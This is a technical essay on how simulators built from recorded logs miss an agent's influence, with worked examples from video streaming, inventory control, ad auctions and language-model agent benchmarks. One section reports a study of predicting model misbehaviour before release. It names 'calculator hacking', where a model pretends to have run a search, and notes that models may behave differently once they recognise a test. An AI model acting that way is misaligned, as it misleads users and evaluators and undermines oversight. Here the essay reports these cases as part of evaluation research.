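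Alomar and colleagues used this check on CausalSim, their simulator for video streaming. Their data came from Puffer, a free television-streaming site that Stanford researchers run as a continuing experiment. A streamed video arrives in chunks of a few seconds, and an algorithm chooses the bitrate before each one. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but makes the chunk larger to download. The player stores downloaded video in a buffer, and the video stalls if the buffer empties.

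### How the old algorithm affects the trace

The usual simulator replays recorded download speeds. It calculates the download time by dividing the size of the chunk that the new algorithm requests by the recorded speed, then updates the buffer. The agent therefore has some influence, since larger chunks take longer. But replaying the speeds means assuming that they would have been the same whatever the agent requested. Alomar and colleagues call this the exogenous-trace assumption.

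The assumption that measured speed doesn't depend on chunk size often fails, because a connection needs time to get up to speed. Bartulovic, Jiang and colleagues (2017) had already warned in *Biases in data-driven networking, and what to do about them* that the policies in use during collection skew network traces. For example, small chunks tend to show lower speeds because they finish before the connection reaches its full rate.

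For example, suppose every download takes half a second to start and then runs at 8 megabits per second (Mbps). A 2-megabit chunk takes 0.75 seconds, so the log shows a speed of 2.7 Mbps. An 8-megabit chunk takes 1.5 seconds, which gives 5.3 Mbps. If the log comes from an algorithm that requested only small chunks, a replay will apply 2.7 Mbps to the large chunks of another algorithm and predict 3 seconds for each. If each chunk holds two seconds of video, the simulated buffer loses a second per chunk and the video soon stalls, whereas the real buffer would gain half a second per chunk.

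Replay can also err in the opposite direction. Replaying the bolder algorithm's log would estimate the cautious algorithm's download times at 0.375 seconds, half the true figure.

### Replaying the conditions instead of the speeds

CausalSim estimates the network conditions behind each recorded speed, then calculates the speed a chunk of a different size would have had under the same conditions. Alomar and colleagues describe this as filling in a table where each column is a recorded download and each row is a possible chunk size. Only one cell per column contains a number, because the viewer downloaded only one version of the chunk.

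To fill in the rest, they assume that a few hidden factors explain the whole table:

$$m = \sum_{j=1}^{r} g_j(a)\,u_j,$$

where $m$ is the recorded quantity, $a$ is the action (here the chunk size), the $u_j$ describe the hidden conditions, and $r$ is small. The download time in the example has this form with $r = 2$. It equals $0.5 + s/c$, where $s$ is the chunk size and $c$ the connection's full rate, so one term is the delay at the start and the other is the size times $1/c$.

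Even with this assumption, one number per column isn't enough to work out the conditions. The randomised trial supplies the rest, because the hidden conditions must have the same distribution in every group. Suppose half the viewers always got small chunks and the other half always got large ones, with median speeds of 2.7 and 5.3 Mbps. Since the two groups have equally good connections, the difference must come from chunk size. If a better connection is faster at every chunk size, the same reasoning applies throughout the distribution, so the slowest tenth of one group corresponds to the slowest tenth of the other.

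CausalSim uses neural networks to do this for many sizes and conditions at once:

1. One network takes the recorded speed and the chunk size and produces an estimate of the hidden conditions.
2. A second network learns to identify, from that estimate alone, which algorithm the viewer had. Any success means that the estimate still contains some of the algorithm's influence, so training adjusts the first network until the second does no better than chance.
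3. A third network has to reproduce the recorded speed from the estimate and the chunk size. Without this requirement, the first network could pass step 2 by giving the same estimate for everyone.
4. To test a new algorithm, the simulator keeps the estimated conditions of a recorded session, substitutes the new algorithm's chunk sizes, and calculates the resulting speeds, download times and buffer levels.

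This method still uses replay, but it replays the estimated conditions. It assumes that the algorithm doesn't affect those conditions, which is more reasonable for the quality of someone's connection than for the speed of a particular download. It also needs a log in which people were assigned to algorithms at random, which most logs don't provide.

### Results on Puffer

The Puffer data covered more than ten months, with over 230,000 sessions and 56 million chunks. Alomar and colleagues predicted the results of one algorithm from the logs of viewers assigned to the others, then compared the predicted stall rate with the rate among the algorithm's own viewers. They did the same with two baseline simulators. The expert-designed one replays recorded speeds and updates the buffer by a known formula. The learned one is a neural network trained on the log to predict what happens next from the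 buffer, chunk size and recorded speed.

| Simulator | Error in the predicted stall rate |
|---|---|
| Expert-designed | 49–68% |
| Learned | 29–187% |
| CausalSim | at most 28% |

If the true stall rate were 2%, a 28% error would mean a prediction of 1.4% or 2.6%, while a 187% overestimate would mean a prediction of 5.7%. CausalSim's error is still large enough to reverse the order of two algorithms whose stall rates differ by a tenth. Across the experiments, CausalSim reduced error by an average of 53% relative to the expert-designed simulator and 61% relative to the learned one.

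A live test gave more direct evidence. Alomar and colleagues retuned an existing algorithm and ran it on Puffer. The ordinary simulator had predicted that it would stall 1.34 times as often as a rival algorithm, but with real viewers it stalled only 0.7 times as often. A tester relying on that simulator would have rejected the algorithm. The test covered only one algorithm on one site, but it checked a prediction about an algorithm that had not yet run, which is the kind of prediction testers usually need.

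The researchers also tested CausalSim on a simulated group of servers, where an algorithm decides which server gets each job. The log records how long each job took, which depends on the job's hidden size and the server's speed. A job that took 10 seconds on a slow server would take 2.5 on one four times as fast, so replaying the recorded 10 seconds would be wrong if the new algorithm sent the job to the faster server. CausalSim predicted processing times much more accurately than ordinary simulation did. Because the servers were simulated, the researchers could check its predictions for individual jobs as well as overall distributions.

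Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the Puffer results. The survey *From Simulation to Deep Learning* (2026) agrees with the diagnosis that the independence of traces from the rest of the simulation "rarely holds". It adds that trace simulation is meant for small, specific changes, and the correction doesn't remove that limit.

*Veritas* (2022) removes the need for a randomised trial by using knowledge of how internet connections work. Its model links the speed a connection could sustain to the speed a download achieved, given the connection's state when the download began. When the researchers switched the simulated viewers to higher video qualities, *Veritas* correctly predicted almost no stalling, while the baseline predicted that the median session would spend about 6.7% of its time stalled. The baseline erred in the same direction as in the example above, where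 a log of small chunks made large ones look too slow. However, the researchers checked these predictions in an emulated network, with no live viewers.

### Would matching have done better?

The baselines didn't include a nearest-neighbour resampler, so the Puffer results don't measure the error of one. Of the three baselines, the learned simulator is the most similar. It used the same recorded features that a resampler could match on, and it could fit almost any relationship between them. It still did badly, because in every recorded step the download time equals the chunk size divided by the recorded speed. A network that learns this rule perfectly will apply the recorded speed to a new chunk size, which is the same mistake a replay makes. A resampler that treated the speed of the current download as part of the state would also make this mistake, however much data it had.

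A resampler can instead match on chunk size and earlier conditions, and take the speed from the record it finds. That speed already includes the effect of chunk size, which is an advantage over replaying speeds. The Puffer comparison provides no evidence against this advantage.

The problem of identifying the connection does carry over. Suppose the state is the speed of the previous download. A speed of 2.7 Mbps can come from a small chunk on the 8 Mbps connection or from a large chunk on a connection with a full rate of 3.2 Mbps. The next large chunk would take 1.5 seconds on the first connection and 3 on the second. If the algorithms in the log mostly kept requesting the same size, nearly all the matches for a large chunk at 2.7 Mbps would come from the slower connection. An agent that switches from small to large chunks on the 8 Mbps connection would then get a download time of about 3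 seconds instead of 1.5, the same wrong answer as in the replay, and the simulation would continue with data from another user's slower connection.

As in the trading example, adding the previous action (here the size of the previous chunk) to the state solves this, provided that some algorithm in the log moved from small chunks to large ones. Randomly assigning algorithms that choose chunk sizes differently makes the log more likely to contain such moves, and it also reduces confounding.

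Sruthi, Rao and Ribeiro (2020), in *Pitfalls of data-driven networking*, tested matching directly, but only in a simulated player. The connection alternated between 1 and 2 Mbps on a five-second cycle, and each chunk was either 1 or 2 megabits. They used the log of one 5,000-chunk video to predict download times in 50 other videos. One method replayed the recorded speeds, another averaged all recorded downloads of the same chunk size, and a third averaged only those that also had the same position in the connection's cycle. The log didn't contain that position, so they inferred it from earlier downloads.

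In one version, an adaptive algorithm produced the log, and 90% of the time it chose the size that suited the current speed. The replay had a median error of about 18%. Matching on both size and inferred position gave an error almost 10 percentage points lower than the replay, and more than 15 points lower than matching on size alone.

A rough calculation shows why matching on size alone works so badly. Small chunks mostly went out when the connection was slow and large ones when it was fast, so both usually took about a second. If the log has equally many chunks from fast and slow periods, and we ignore downloads that span a change in speed, the small ones average 0.95 seconds and the large ones 1.1. Doubling the chunk size then seems to add only 16% to the download time, although it adds 100% under any given conditions, so matching on size alone misses most of the agent's influence.

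Random chunk sizes in the log remove this confounding, so the estimated average effect of chunk size is about right. But Sruthi and colleagues found that matching on size alone did worse than the replay. Matching on size gives the same prediction for a chunk whether the connection is fast or slow at the time, while the replay at least preserves the order of good and bad periods.

That order is especially important for stalls, which usually follow several slow downloads in a row. Suppose one download in ten is slow, and slow ones come in long runs. A resampler whose state contains no information about the connection would draw each download independently, so it would produce five slow ones in a row only once in 100,000 attempts and predict far too few stalls. However, Sruthi and colleagues gave the resampler the least informative state possible, while giving their own method the connection's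 two speeds and the length of its cycle. A resampler that matched on several recent sizes and speeds would probably do much better than one that matched on size alone.

### Stock control, where replay works

Replay has worked well for deciding how much stock a retailer should order. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) trained an ordering policy for Amazon by replaying historical demand, prices, costs and delivery times. They assumed that the policy's orders affect none of these. Orders do affect the stock in the warehouse, but the simulator can calculate that exactly by adding deliveries and subtracting sales.

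The recorded sales still needed a correction, because they depend on the old policy:

$$\text{sales} = \min(\text{demand}, \text{stock}).$$

If a product sold out, the log doesn't show how many more people would have bought it. Replaying sales as if they were demand would teach the new policy never to stock more than the old one did. Madeka and colleagues used visits to the product's web page to estimate the missing demand. For example, if six of the 30 people who saw the page while the product was in stock bought it, and another 20 people saw the page after it sold out, the corrected demand is ten. As in CausalSim, the replay uses an estimate of an underlying quantity that wasn't recorded, but here the page visits make that quantity much easier to estimate.

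Amazon then assigned products at random to the new policy or to its production system. The new policy outperformed the baselines in live use, as it had in simulation. This supports the simulator's ranking, although a simulator can rank two policies correctly and still misestimate the difference between them.

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Alibaba. By October 2025, it managed restocking for every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Its simulator also replays demand, with estimates for the periods when a product was out of stock, and treats delivery times as fixed. Xie and colleagues take the system's live success as evidence that this simplified model is good enough, and say that in their experience, easier training outweighs the benefit of more complicated dynamics. Live success is a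 weaker test of the simulator than a comparison of predicted and actual stockout rates. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained with fixed delivery times may run short of stock if real ones vary a lot.

Replay suits this problem because demand depends little on what the agent orders. It is less suitable when an order is big enough to delay the supplier, or when a shop is out of stock so often that its customers stop coming.

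### Auctions and recommendations

Advertising platforms use logs to rerun past auctions under new rules. *Practical Constrained Optimization of Auction Mechanisms in E-Commerce Sponsored Search Advertising* (2018) describes a simulator at Alibaba that takes the recorded advertisements and bids, applies the new ranking and pricing rules, and determines which advertisements would have won. The logs don't show who would have clicked on them, so the simulator uses predicted click rates and adjusts them until their average matches the actual rate.

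A simulator that reproduces an ad auction correctly can still predict the wrong number of clicks if an ad's position affects how many people click on it. *Optimal Delivery with Budget Constraint in E-Commerce Advertising* (2019) compared a replay simulator with the live system and found that the gap in clicks shrank considerably once the simulator allowed for this position bias. The gap in cost also shrank when the simulator calculated the price the auction would charge per click instead of using the original bid. Both corrections account for effects of the platform's own decisions, but not for how advertisers might change their bids under the new rules.

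According to *Online Model Evaluation in a Large-Scale Computational Advertising Platform* (2015), a company that bids on behalf of advertisers usually keeps records only of the auctions it won and has no access to the exchange's logs. A new model that bids higher would win auctions that are missing from the company's log, so neither replay nor resampling could measure the value of those extra impressions. The paper reports that offline success repeatedly failed to carry over to live traffic.

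Recommendation systems have the same difficulty. *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes the weak or missing correlation between offline and online comparisons as an open challenge, although companies still use offline tests to choose which changes to test in a live trial.

One possible reason is that an overall score gives little weight to the cases that a change affects. *CTE-Bench* (2026) measures this exactly for software services, where running the changed program gives the true response to every call. The changes altered the responses to 2,476 of 10,200 calls. Replaying the unchanged service was right on 75.7% of all calls but on none of the altered ones, so a tester who looked only at the overall figure could miss that the replay had captured none of the change's influence.

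### Influence that a trial misses

A randomised trial can also get an algorithm's influence wrong if the people who have the new algorithm affect those who don't. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple laboratory example. Ten applications share a link, and some of them open two connections instead of one. The link divides its capacity equally among connections. With a capacity of 10 gigabits per second, the speeds are as follows.

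| Applications using two connections | Speed with two | Speed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.00 | – |

Whatever share of applications the tester assigns to two connections, those applications appear to be twice as fast. But if all ten switch, nobody gains anything. In symbols, a trial with a share $p$ of users on the new algorithm measures

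$$\mu_T(p) - \mu_C(p),$$

the difference between the average outcomes of the two groups. The effect of full deployment is $\mu_T(1) - \mu_C(0)$. The two are equal if users don't affect one another, but here the first is a doubling and the second is zero.

The same problem affected a real trial at Netflix, which had lowered its maximum video quality during the pandemic to relieve congested networks. In an ordinary trial, viewers with the limit seemed to have 5% lower throughput and, according to APNIC's *Reducing bias of networking A/B tests* (2022), 5–15% longer round-trip times. Both groups shared the same congested links, so viewers without the limit could use the capacity it freed. Spang and colleagues then compared two similar links, applying the limit to most of the traffic on only one of them, and found that round-trip times improved by 25%.

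A log-based simulator could match the first trial perfectly and still predict the wrong direction of effect for full deployment. If few people had the new algorithm when the log was recorded, the log reflects network conditions created mostly by the old one. This is probably a minor problem for the Puffer results, because a small research site contributes little of the traffic on most links. It would be more serious for a large service, or for a trading strategy that many firms adopt at once.

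One remedy is a switchback experiment, which uses the new algorithm for all traffic on some days and the old one on others. Spang and colleagues calculated from the paired-link data that this design would have avoided most of the bias. Its log would also be more useful for resampling, since it would include days when all traffic used the new algorithm. But frequent switching gives people little time to adapt to either algorithm. Ordinary trials usually last only weeks, so they too can miss changes in behaviour that take months.

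## Tests of language-model agents on recorded interactions

A language-model agent reads and writes text and calls tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. Testers can run a new agent on logs of earlier sessions, much as they would run a trading agent on old order books. These tests work fairly well for lookups but less well once the agent changes something, because the recorded answers still describe the world before the change. Many also leave out how people respond to the agent, either because the test ends with the agent's reply or because another language model plays the user.

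### A refund missing from the log

For a language-model agent, the state is the whole session so far, including the instructions, messages, tool calls and results. The action is the next message or tool call. The tool's response or the user's answer completes the transition.

Suppose a customer's account shows $60 due, of which $40 is a mistake. The support agents in the log had no authority to pay refunds and passed such cases to a manager. The new agent refunds the $40 itself and then checks the balance, which should now be $20. A resampler that matches on the text of the current call finds an earlier lookup of the same account and returns $60. The agent may conclude that the refund failed and pay it again, so an agent that never checked its work would do better in this test.

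A cut-off on matching distance would not catch the error, because the two lookups are identical and the distance between them is zero. The refund is hidden state, like the previous order in the trading example. The tester could match on the whole session instead, but a text comparison gives the refund very little weight. If the session is 1,000 words long and the refund takes up ten of them, a recorded session about the same complaint but without a refund can share 99% of its words. A recorded session with a refund to a different customer for a different product would share far fewer, even though it would show what happens to a balance after a refund.

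Sessions also diverge quickly. If five calls are plausible at each step, ten steps allow almost 10 million different sequences, so after one unusual call the agent's session may no longer resemble any recorded one.

### Text similarity as a measure

Testers use text similarity to search the log, and also to judge whether a simulated response is realistic. A simple version counts shared words. If no word repeats within a reply, the cosine similarity of two replies with $n_1$ and $n_2$ words is

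$$\frac{\text{number of shared words}}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}.$$

Suppose the correct response to the lookup is "Account 4471, status active, balance due 20 dollars". The outdated response, with 60 in place of 20, shares seven of eight words with it and scores 0.88. "The customer still owes 20 dollars" is correct but scores only 0.29. Comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts, works better for paraphrases, but two replies that differ only in a number can still have similar embeddings.

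In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, MirrorAPI, to imitate more than 7,000 online tools. They compared its responses with real ones using embeddings and BLEU, a score based on shared runs of up to four words. GPT-4o also graded how well each response followed the tool's documentation and the request. The table shows the results for successful calls to tools not in the training data.

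| Simulator | BLEU | Embedding similarity (out of 100) | Grade (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.4 | 63.1 | 5.93 |
| o1-preview | 19.2 | 65.6 | 7.67 |
| MirrorAPI | 35.6 | 69.9 | 6.86 |

Which simulator is best depends on the measure, and the simulators' embedding scores are nearly the same. It is more useful to check whether agents succeed equally often with real and simulated tools. Guo and colleagues did this on 158 queries with three agents, each using two search methods. Success rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real tools, while rates with responses written by GPT-4o were clearly lower. With 158 queries, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the test can't detect small differences. MirrorAPI also receives only the documentation and the current request, so its responses can't take account of earlier events such as a refund.

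*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) trains simulators on whether the predicted response would still support the agent's next action in the real session, rather than on how closely its wording matches the real response. In the refund example, a reply of $60 would score badly if the real agent then closed the case.

### Cached tool responses

The simplest design stores every tool call with its response and returns the stored response when an agent makes the same call. *StableToolBench* (2024) looks up each call by the tool's category and name, the function and the arguments. If the cache has no match, it calls the real tool, and if that is unavailable, a language model writes a response. It then caches the new response. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) tries the cache, real tool and simulator in the same order.

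Neither is a nearest-neighbour method, because the cache accepts only exact matches. In the refund example, the refund would go to the real payment system or to the language model, but the cache would return $60 for the balance lookup because the lookup key doesn't include the agent's earlier actions.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, built a simulator that is much closer to a nearest-neighbour resampler. They recorded calls to 993 tools on 240 servers and used the records to train and test agents. If an agent's call is identical to a recorded one, the simulator returns the recorded output. Otherwise, it retrieves the most similar recorded calls, and a language model returns one of their outputs, writes a new one based on them (for example, if the agent asked for a different file format), or rejects the call with an error.

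They counted the outcomes of 124,765 calls, made by one small model at different stages of training.

| What the agent received | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Recorded output of an identical call | 33.1% |
| Recorded output of an equivalent call | 18.4% |
| New output written by the language model | 13.8% |
| Error message | 34.7% |

About half of all calls got a recorded output, and more than a third got an error. In successful runs, 75.8% of calls exactly matched the reference solution, while in failed runs, 66.8% were major departures from the recorded calls. Lu and colleagues conclude that the errors mostly affect calls that were wrong anyway. But a simulator that rejected valid alternatives would produce the same pattern, because the rejection could make the run fail. The simulator does accept some alternatives, since 13.8% of calls in successful runs were major departures. Finding out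 how many of the rejected calls were valid would require sending them to the live servers.

The refund problem can't arise in *Firefly*, because Lu and colleagues kept only servers that retain no information from one call to the next. Caching is therefore a reasonable choice for their tools, but their results provide no evidence about calls that change stored data.

A similar caution applies to the ranking of agents. Training in the simulator raised the small model's success rate from 28.1% to 41.5%, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 42.2%. But the model was tested in the same simulator, and may have learned which kinds of calls have recorded answers. It also learned something more general, since its success rate on file tasks with real servers in another benchmark rose from 40% to 60%.

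*Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) describes a stricter simulator. It returns the prepared result if a call means the same as the one in the reference solution, and a failure signal otherwise. An agent that solved the customer's problem in an unrecorded way would score no better than one that did nothing useful.

Caching works best when the agent only looks things up. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 250,000 cached records to test agents that plan group trips. Searching for a hotel hardly affects its price, so the recorded answer remains fair. The travellers, however, are language models told not to volunteer their preferences, and a setting determines in advance which of them can compromise. An agent can influence them only as their instructions allow, and the hotel and fare records contain no evidence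 on whether real travellers would react similarly.

### Recorded conversations with a new reply

OpenAI tests new models on conversations that people had with older ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take a recorded conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next reply. They predict how often various kinds of misbehaviour will occur after release by counting how often they occur in these replies.

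This method also differs from nearest-neighbour resampling. The new model starts from an exact recorded state, so there is no matching error, and the simulation ends before the environment has to respond. The method discards the user's recorded next message because that message answered the old model's reply.

A model is less likely to recognise a test that starts from real conversations. GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, and it classified at least 98.9% of sessions from traditional tests as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for resampled conversations was close to the rate for real ones. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the low rate makes the results more believable.

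The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its advantage was limited to categories whose rates changed substantially, where it was more accurate in eight of 11.

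The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from GPT-5.2's deployment and one from its own. In the second set, people had already been responding to GPT-5.4. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ and $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the two simulated rates, and $r(5.4)$ for the rate in actual use. The total error factor then splits into two parts:

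$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using the old model's conversations. It includes part of the agent's influence, namely how users' messages depend on the model's earlier replies. The second measures technical differences between the simulation and the real service, which caused most of the largest errors. Without these differences, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

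This suggests that, for these misbehaviour rates, users' responses to the new model mattered less than the technical differences. But the comparison is a limited measure of influence, because people's topics also changed between releases, which could add to the effect of the model's replies or partly cancel it. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are also similar products from one company, and misbehaved at similar rates in many categories. A model with a very different tone could change its users' behaviour much more.

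The method also doesn't measure how the new reply affects the user. If a model makes a mistake, the user may correct it, lose patience or act on bad advice, but the simulation ends before any of that happens. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss how users and models adapt to each other over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their predictions, but they were predicting the rate of misbehaviour in single replies.

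They also tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI wrote on its alignment blog that there was "little reason to assume this would work". The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

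### Simulating the tools as well

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies, so a test has to continue past the first one. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tool responses, and tested this method on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using the coding agent Codex. The simulator had access to the original session, a database of past calls and their responses, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands on a copy of the code as it stood at the time.

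Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% with them, about as often as if it had guessed. As with the order-book simulators, this resemblance is weak evidence that the simulation responds realistically to the agent.

The resources also differ in how well they handle writes. An agent can change a file in the copy of the code, and a later command can read the changed file. If the agent issues a refund in a read-only payment system, the simulator would have to invent the confirmation and the new balance. Williams and colleagues point out that the original session helps least when the new agent takes a very different path.

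### Language models in place of the environment

Some simulators use recorded sessions only as examples. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives descriptions of the tools, one reference session and the history so far, and writes the next response. When an agent requested a customer's details and the reference session had none, the model made up an address, a date of birth and a membership level. The model could use information about an earlier refund, since it would be in the history, but nothing forces the model's later responses to be consistent with that refund.

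The study found that agents trained in the simulation succeeded on 64.7% of office tasks involving two applications, against 60.8% for agents trained in the real environment. One likely reason is that the simulator gave more helpful feedback. It explained that a meeting clashed with a lunch break, while the real environment gave only a short, fixed error message. Good training results are therefore weak evidence that a simulator accurately reproduces the real environment.

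In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the effects of an agent's actions persist. In their example, an agent deletes the file report.txt. The deletion may produce no visible output, but trying to read the file many steps later should fail. A search for similar past calls would probably return the contents of some file instead.

Their system, Trace2Env, first turns recorded sessions into a "worldbook". This contains the available actions, the kinds of facts that can change, the recorded transitions, and rules that a language model has inferred from them. During a test, the system works through these steps:

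1. It keeps a separate list of what is currently true in the session, such as which files exist.
2. When the agent acts, a language model consults the list, the session's history and relevant parts of the worldbook.
3. It labels each retrieved record as supporting evidence, as uncertain, or as useful only for the format of the response. A recorded file listing may show what listings look like without implying that the same files exist now.
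4. It proposes a response and a set of changes to the list.
5. A program checks the changes against the worldbook's rules and saves them if they pass.

Trace2Env retrieves similar cases, as a resampler does, but it writes a new response instead of reusing a recorded one. In the refund example, it could infer from another customer's refund that the balance should fall, then subtract $40 from this customer's balance.

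Long and colleagues measured fidelity in two ways. In the first, a model predicted the next response in a real session, and another model graded the prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score over seven environments was 69.5 out of 100 for a plain prompt, 73.8 for a prompt with the five most similar recorded turns, and 75.9 for Trace2Env. The prompt with similar turns, which is the closest of the three to nearest-neighbour resampling, scored slightly higher than Trace2Env in two environments. In a separate experiment on terminal sessions, adding recorded examples to the worldbook raised the score, but adding only inferred rules did not.

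The second measure, the consistency ratio, is more informative about the agent's influence. An agent carried out tasks in the simulation, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real environment. If the simulator had responded wrongly to an action, the later actions would often fail in the replay. The ratio is the success rate in this replay divided by the agent's normal success rate in the real environment.

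| Environment | Simulator | Success in reality | Success in simulation | Success when replayed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Plain prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.91 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | Plain prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.71 |

In the simulator with the plain prompt, the agent completed 97% of the household tasks, but almost none of its solutions worked in the real game. In one case, it used the command "put", which the real game doesn't support. The plain simulator reported that the object was in place and treated it as being there until the end. Trace2Env correctly left the object in the agent's hands, and the agent found the valid command, "move".

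This is good evidence that a simulator built from recorded sessions can carry an agent's changes forward. The test did not include the prompt with five similar turns, so it is unknown how well a method closer to resampling would have done. The ratio also compares overall success rates, so it could equal 1 even if the agent succeeded at different tasks in the two settings. *Beyond State Consistency* uses a pairwise version for this or a similar reason. Both environments are text games in which nobody else acts, so the results concern lasting changes to objects and provide no evidence about users.

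### From recorded tests to live ones

Tests of agents that operate phones and computers often compare each action with the one a person took in a recording. *MobiBench* (2025) argues that this penalises agents for choosing equally valid alternatives. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives an example in which the worse agent scores higher. One agent chooses the recorded action 20% of the time and a different valid action 70% of the time, so it is right in 90% of cases. Another chooses the recorded action 40% of the time and a different valid one 10% of the time, so it is right in only 50% of cases, but the test gives it twice the first agent's score.

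Two papers offer partial remedies. *ElderBench* (2026) records several valid ways of doing each task and merges equivalent screens into a graph, so an agent can switch from one person's route to another's, but it still can't follow a route that no annotator took. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) keeps the agent's own reasoning in the history as long as its actions match the recording, and substitutes the recorded step when they don't. The agent's mistakes therefore don't affect later screens.

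Comparisons between recorded and live tests have given mixed results. *UItron* (2025) found that the same models consistently scored higher on live Chinese phone apps than on recorded tasks, and suggests that this is because live apps let them explore and recover from errors. *OpenCUA* (2025) reports a clear positive correlation between scores on recorded steps and success in a live desktop environment, but its live test allowed only 15 steps, which left little room to recover from errors. Recorded tests may predict live results less well for agents that have time to correct themselves.

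*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on sessions recorded with GPT-4o and used it to simulate several environments for seven agents, all models from 2025 or earlier. Readers can use the reported figures to check whether the agents rank in the same order in the simulated environments as in the real ones. "Real" here means the original benchmark program. WebShop, for example, is an artificial online shop.

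| Agent | WebShop, real | WebShop, simulated | SciWorld, real | SciWorld, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 33.0% | 68.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 17.4% | 35.0% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 21.1% | 56.0% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 12.2% | 43.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.7% | 14.9% | 36.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.0% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 12.0% |

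The rank correlation between real and simulated success is 0.93 for WebShop and 0.68 for SciWorld. In WebShop, the simulation understates every agent's success but only changes the order of agents with adjacent ranks. In SciWorld, it ranks GPT-4 Turbo above Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Claude's real success rate is almost twice as high. Comparing two versions of the same agent would be a harder test, because agents this different in ability are fairly easy to rank.

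The simulation was also less reliable for agents that behaved unlike GPT-4o, which had produced the log. In WebShop, the consistency ratio was 0.16 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A more varied log can make the simulation more reliable. In a SciWorld experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues replaced 4,000 GPT-4o sessions with 1,000 from each of four agents, and the ratio for GPT-4o mini rose from 0.49 to 0.81, even though GPT-4o mini was not one of the four.

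Search results were the hardest part of WebShop to simulate because they vary so much. Starting the simulation from real search results raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1.

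## Ways to put the agent's influence back

Testers can recover influence that a simulator would otherwise miss by using a more varied log, calculating part of the environment's response, adding a response that the log doesn't contain, or removing earlier traders' effects from the record. Each remedy deals with some of the four causes of missing influence (hidden state, poor coverage, confounding and adaptation) and adds its own assumption.

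### Resampling only what the agent cannot affect

A resampler can split the environment in the same way as the stock-control simulators at Amazon and Alibaba. It draws the exogenous part, demand, from similar past weeks and calculates the stock from the agent's orders by known rules. If $a_k$ is the order placed in week $k$, $v_k$ its delivery time and $D_t$ the demand in week $t$, the deliveries $J_t$ and the closing stock $I_t$ are

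$$J_t = \sum_{k<t} a_k\,\mathbf{1}\{v_k = t-k\}, \qquad I_t = \max(I_{t-1} + J_t - D_t,\ 0).$$

Suppose the warehouse starts with 10 units, delivery takes a week, and the resampled demand is 8, 9 and 7. An agent that orders 5 units a week runs out in the second week and loses four sales by the end of the third. An agent that orders 12 a week never runs out and finishes with 10 units. The log needn't contain an order for 12, so this method solves the coverage problem for orders. It also counts goods in transit, which a record of shelf stock alone would leave out.

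The search for similar weeks should use season and recent demand, but not stock. If the old managers stocked up before holidays, full warehouses in the log came before busy weeks. A search that also matched on stock would therefore give high demand to any agent that overordered, as if overordering raised demand.

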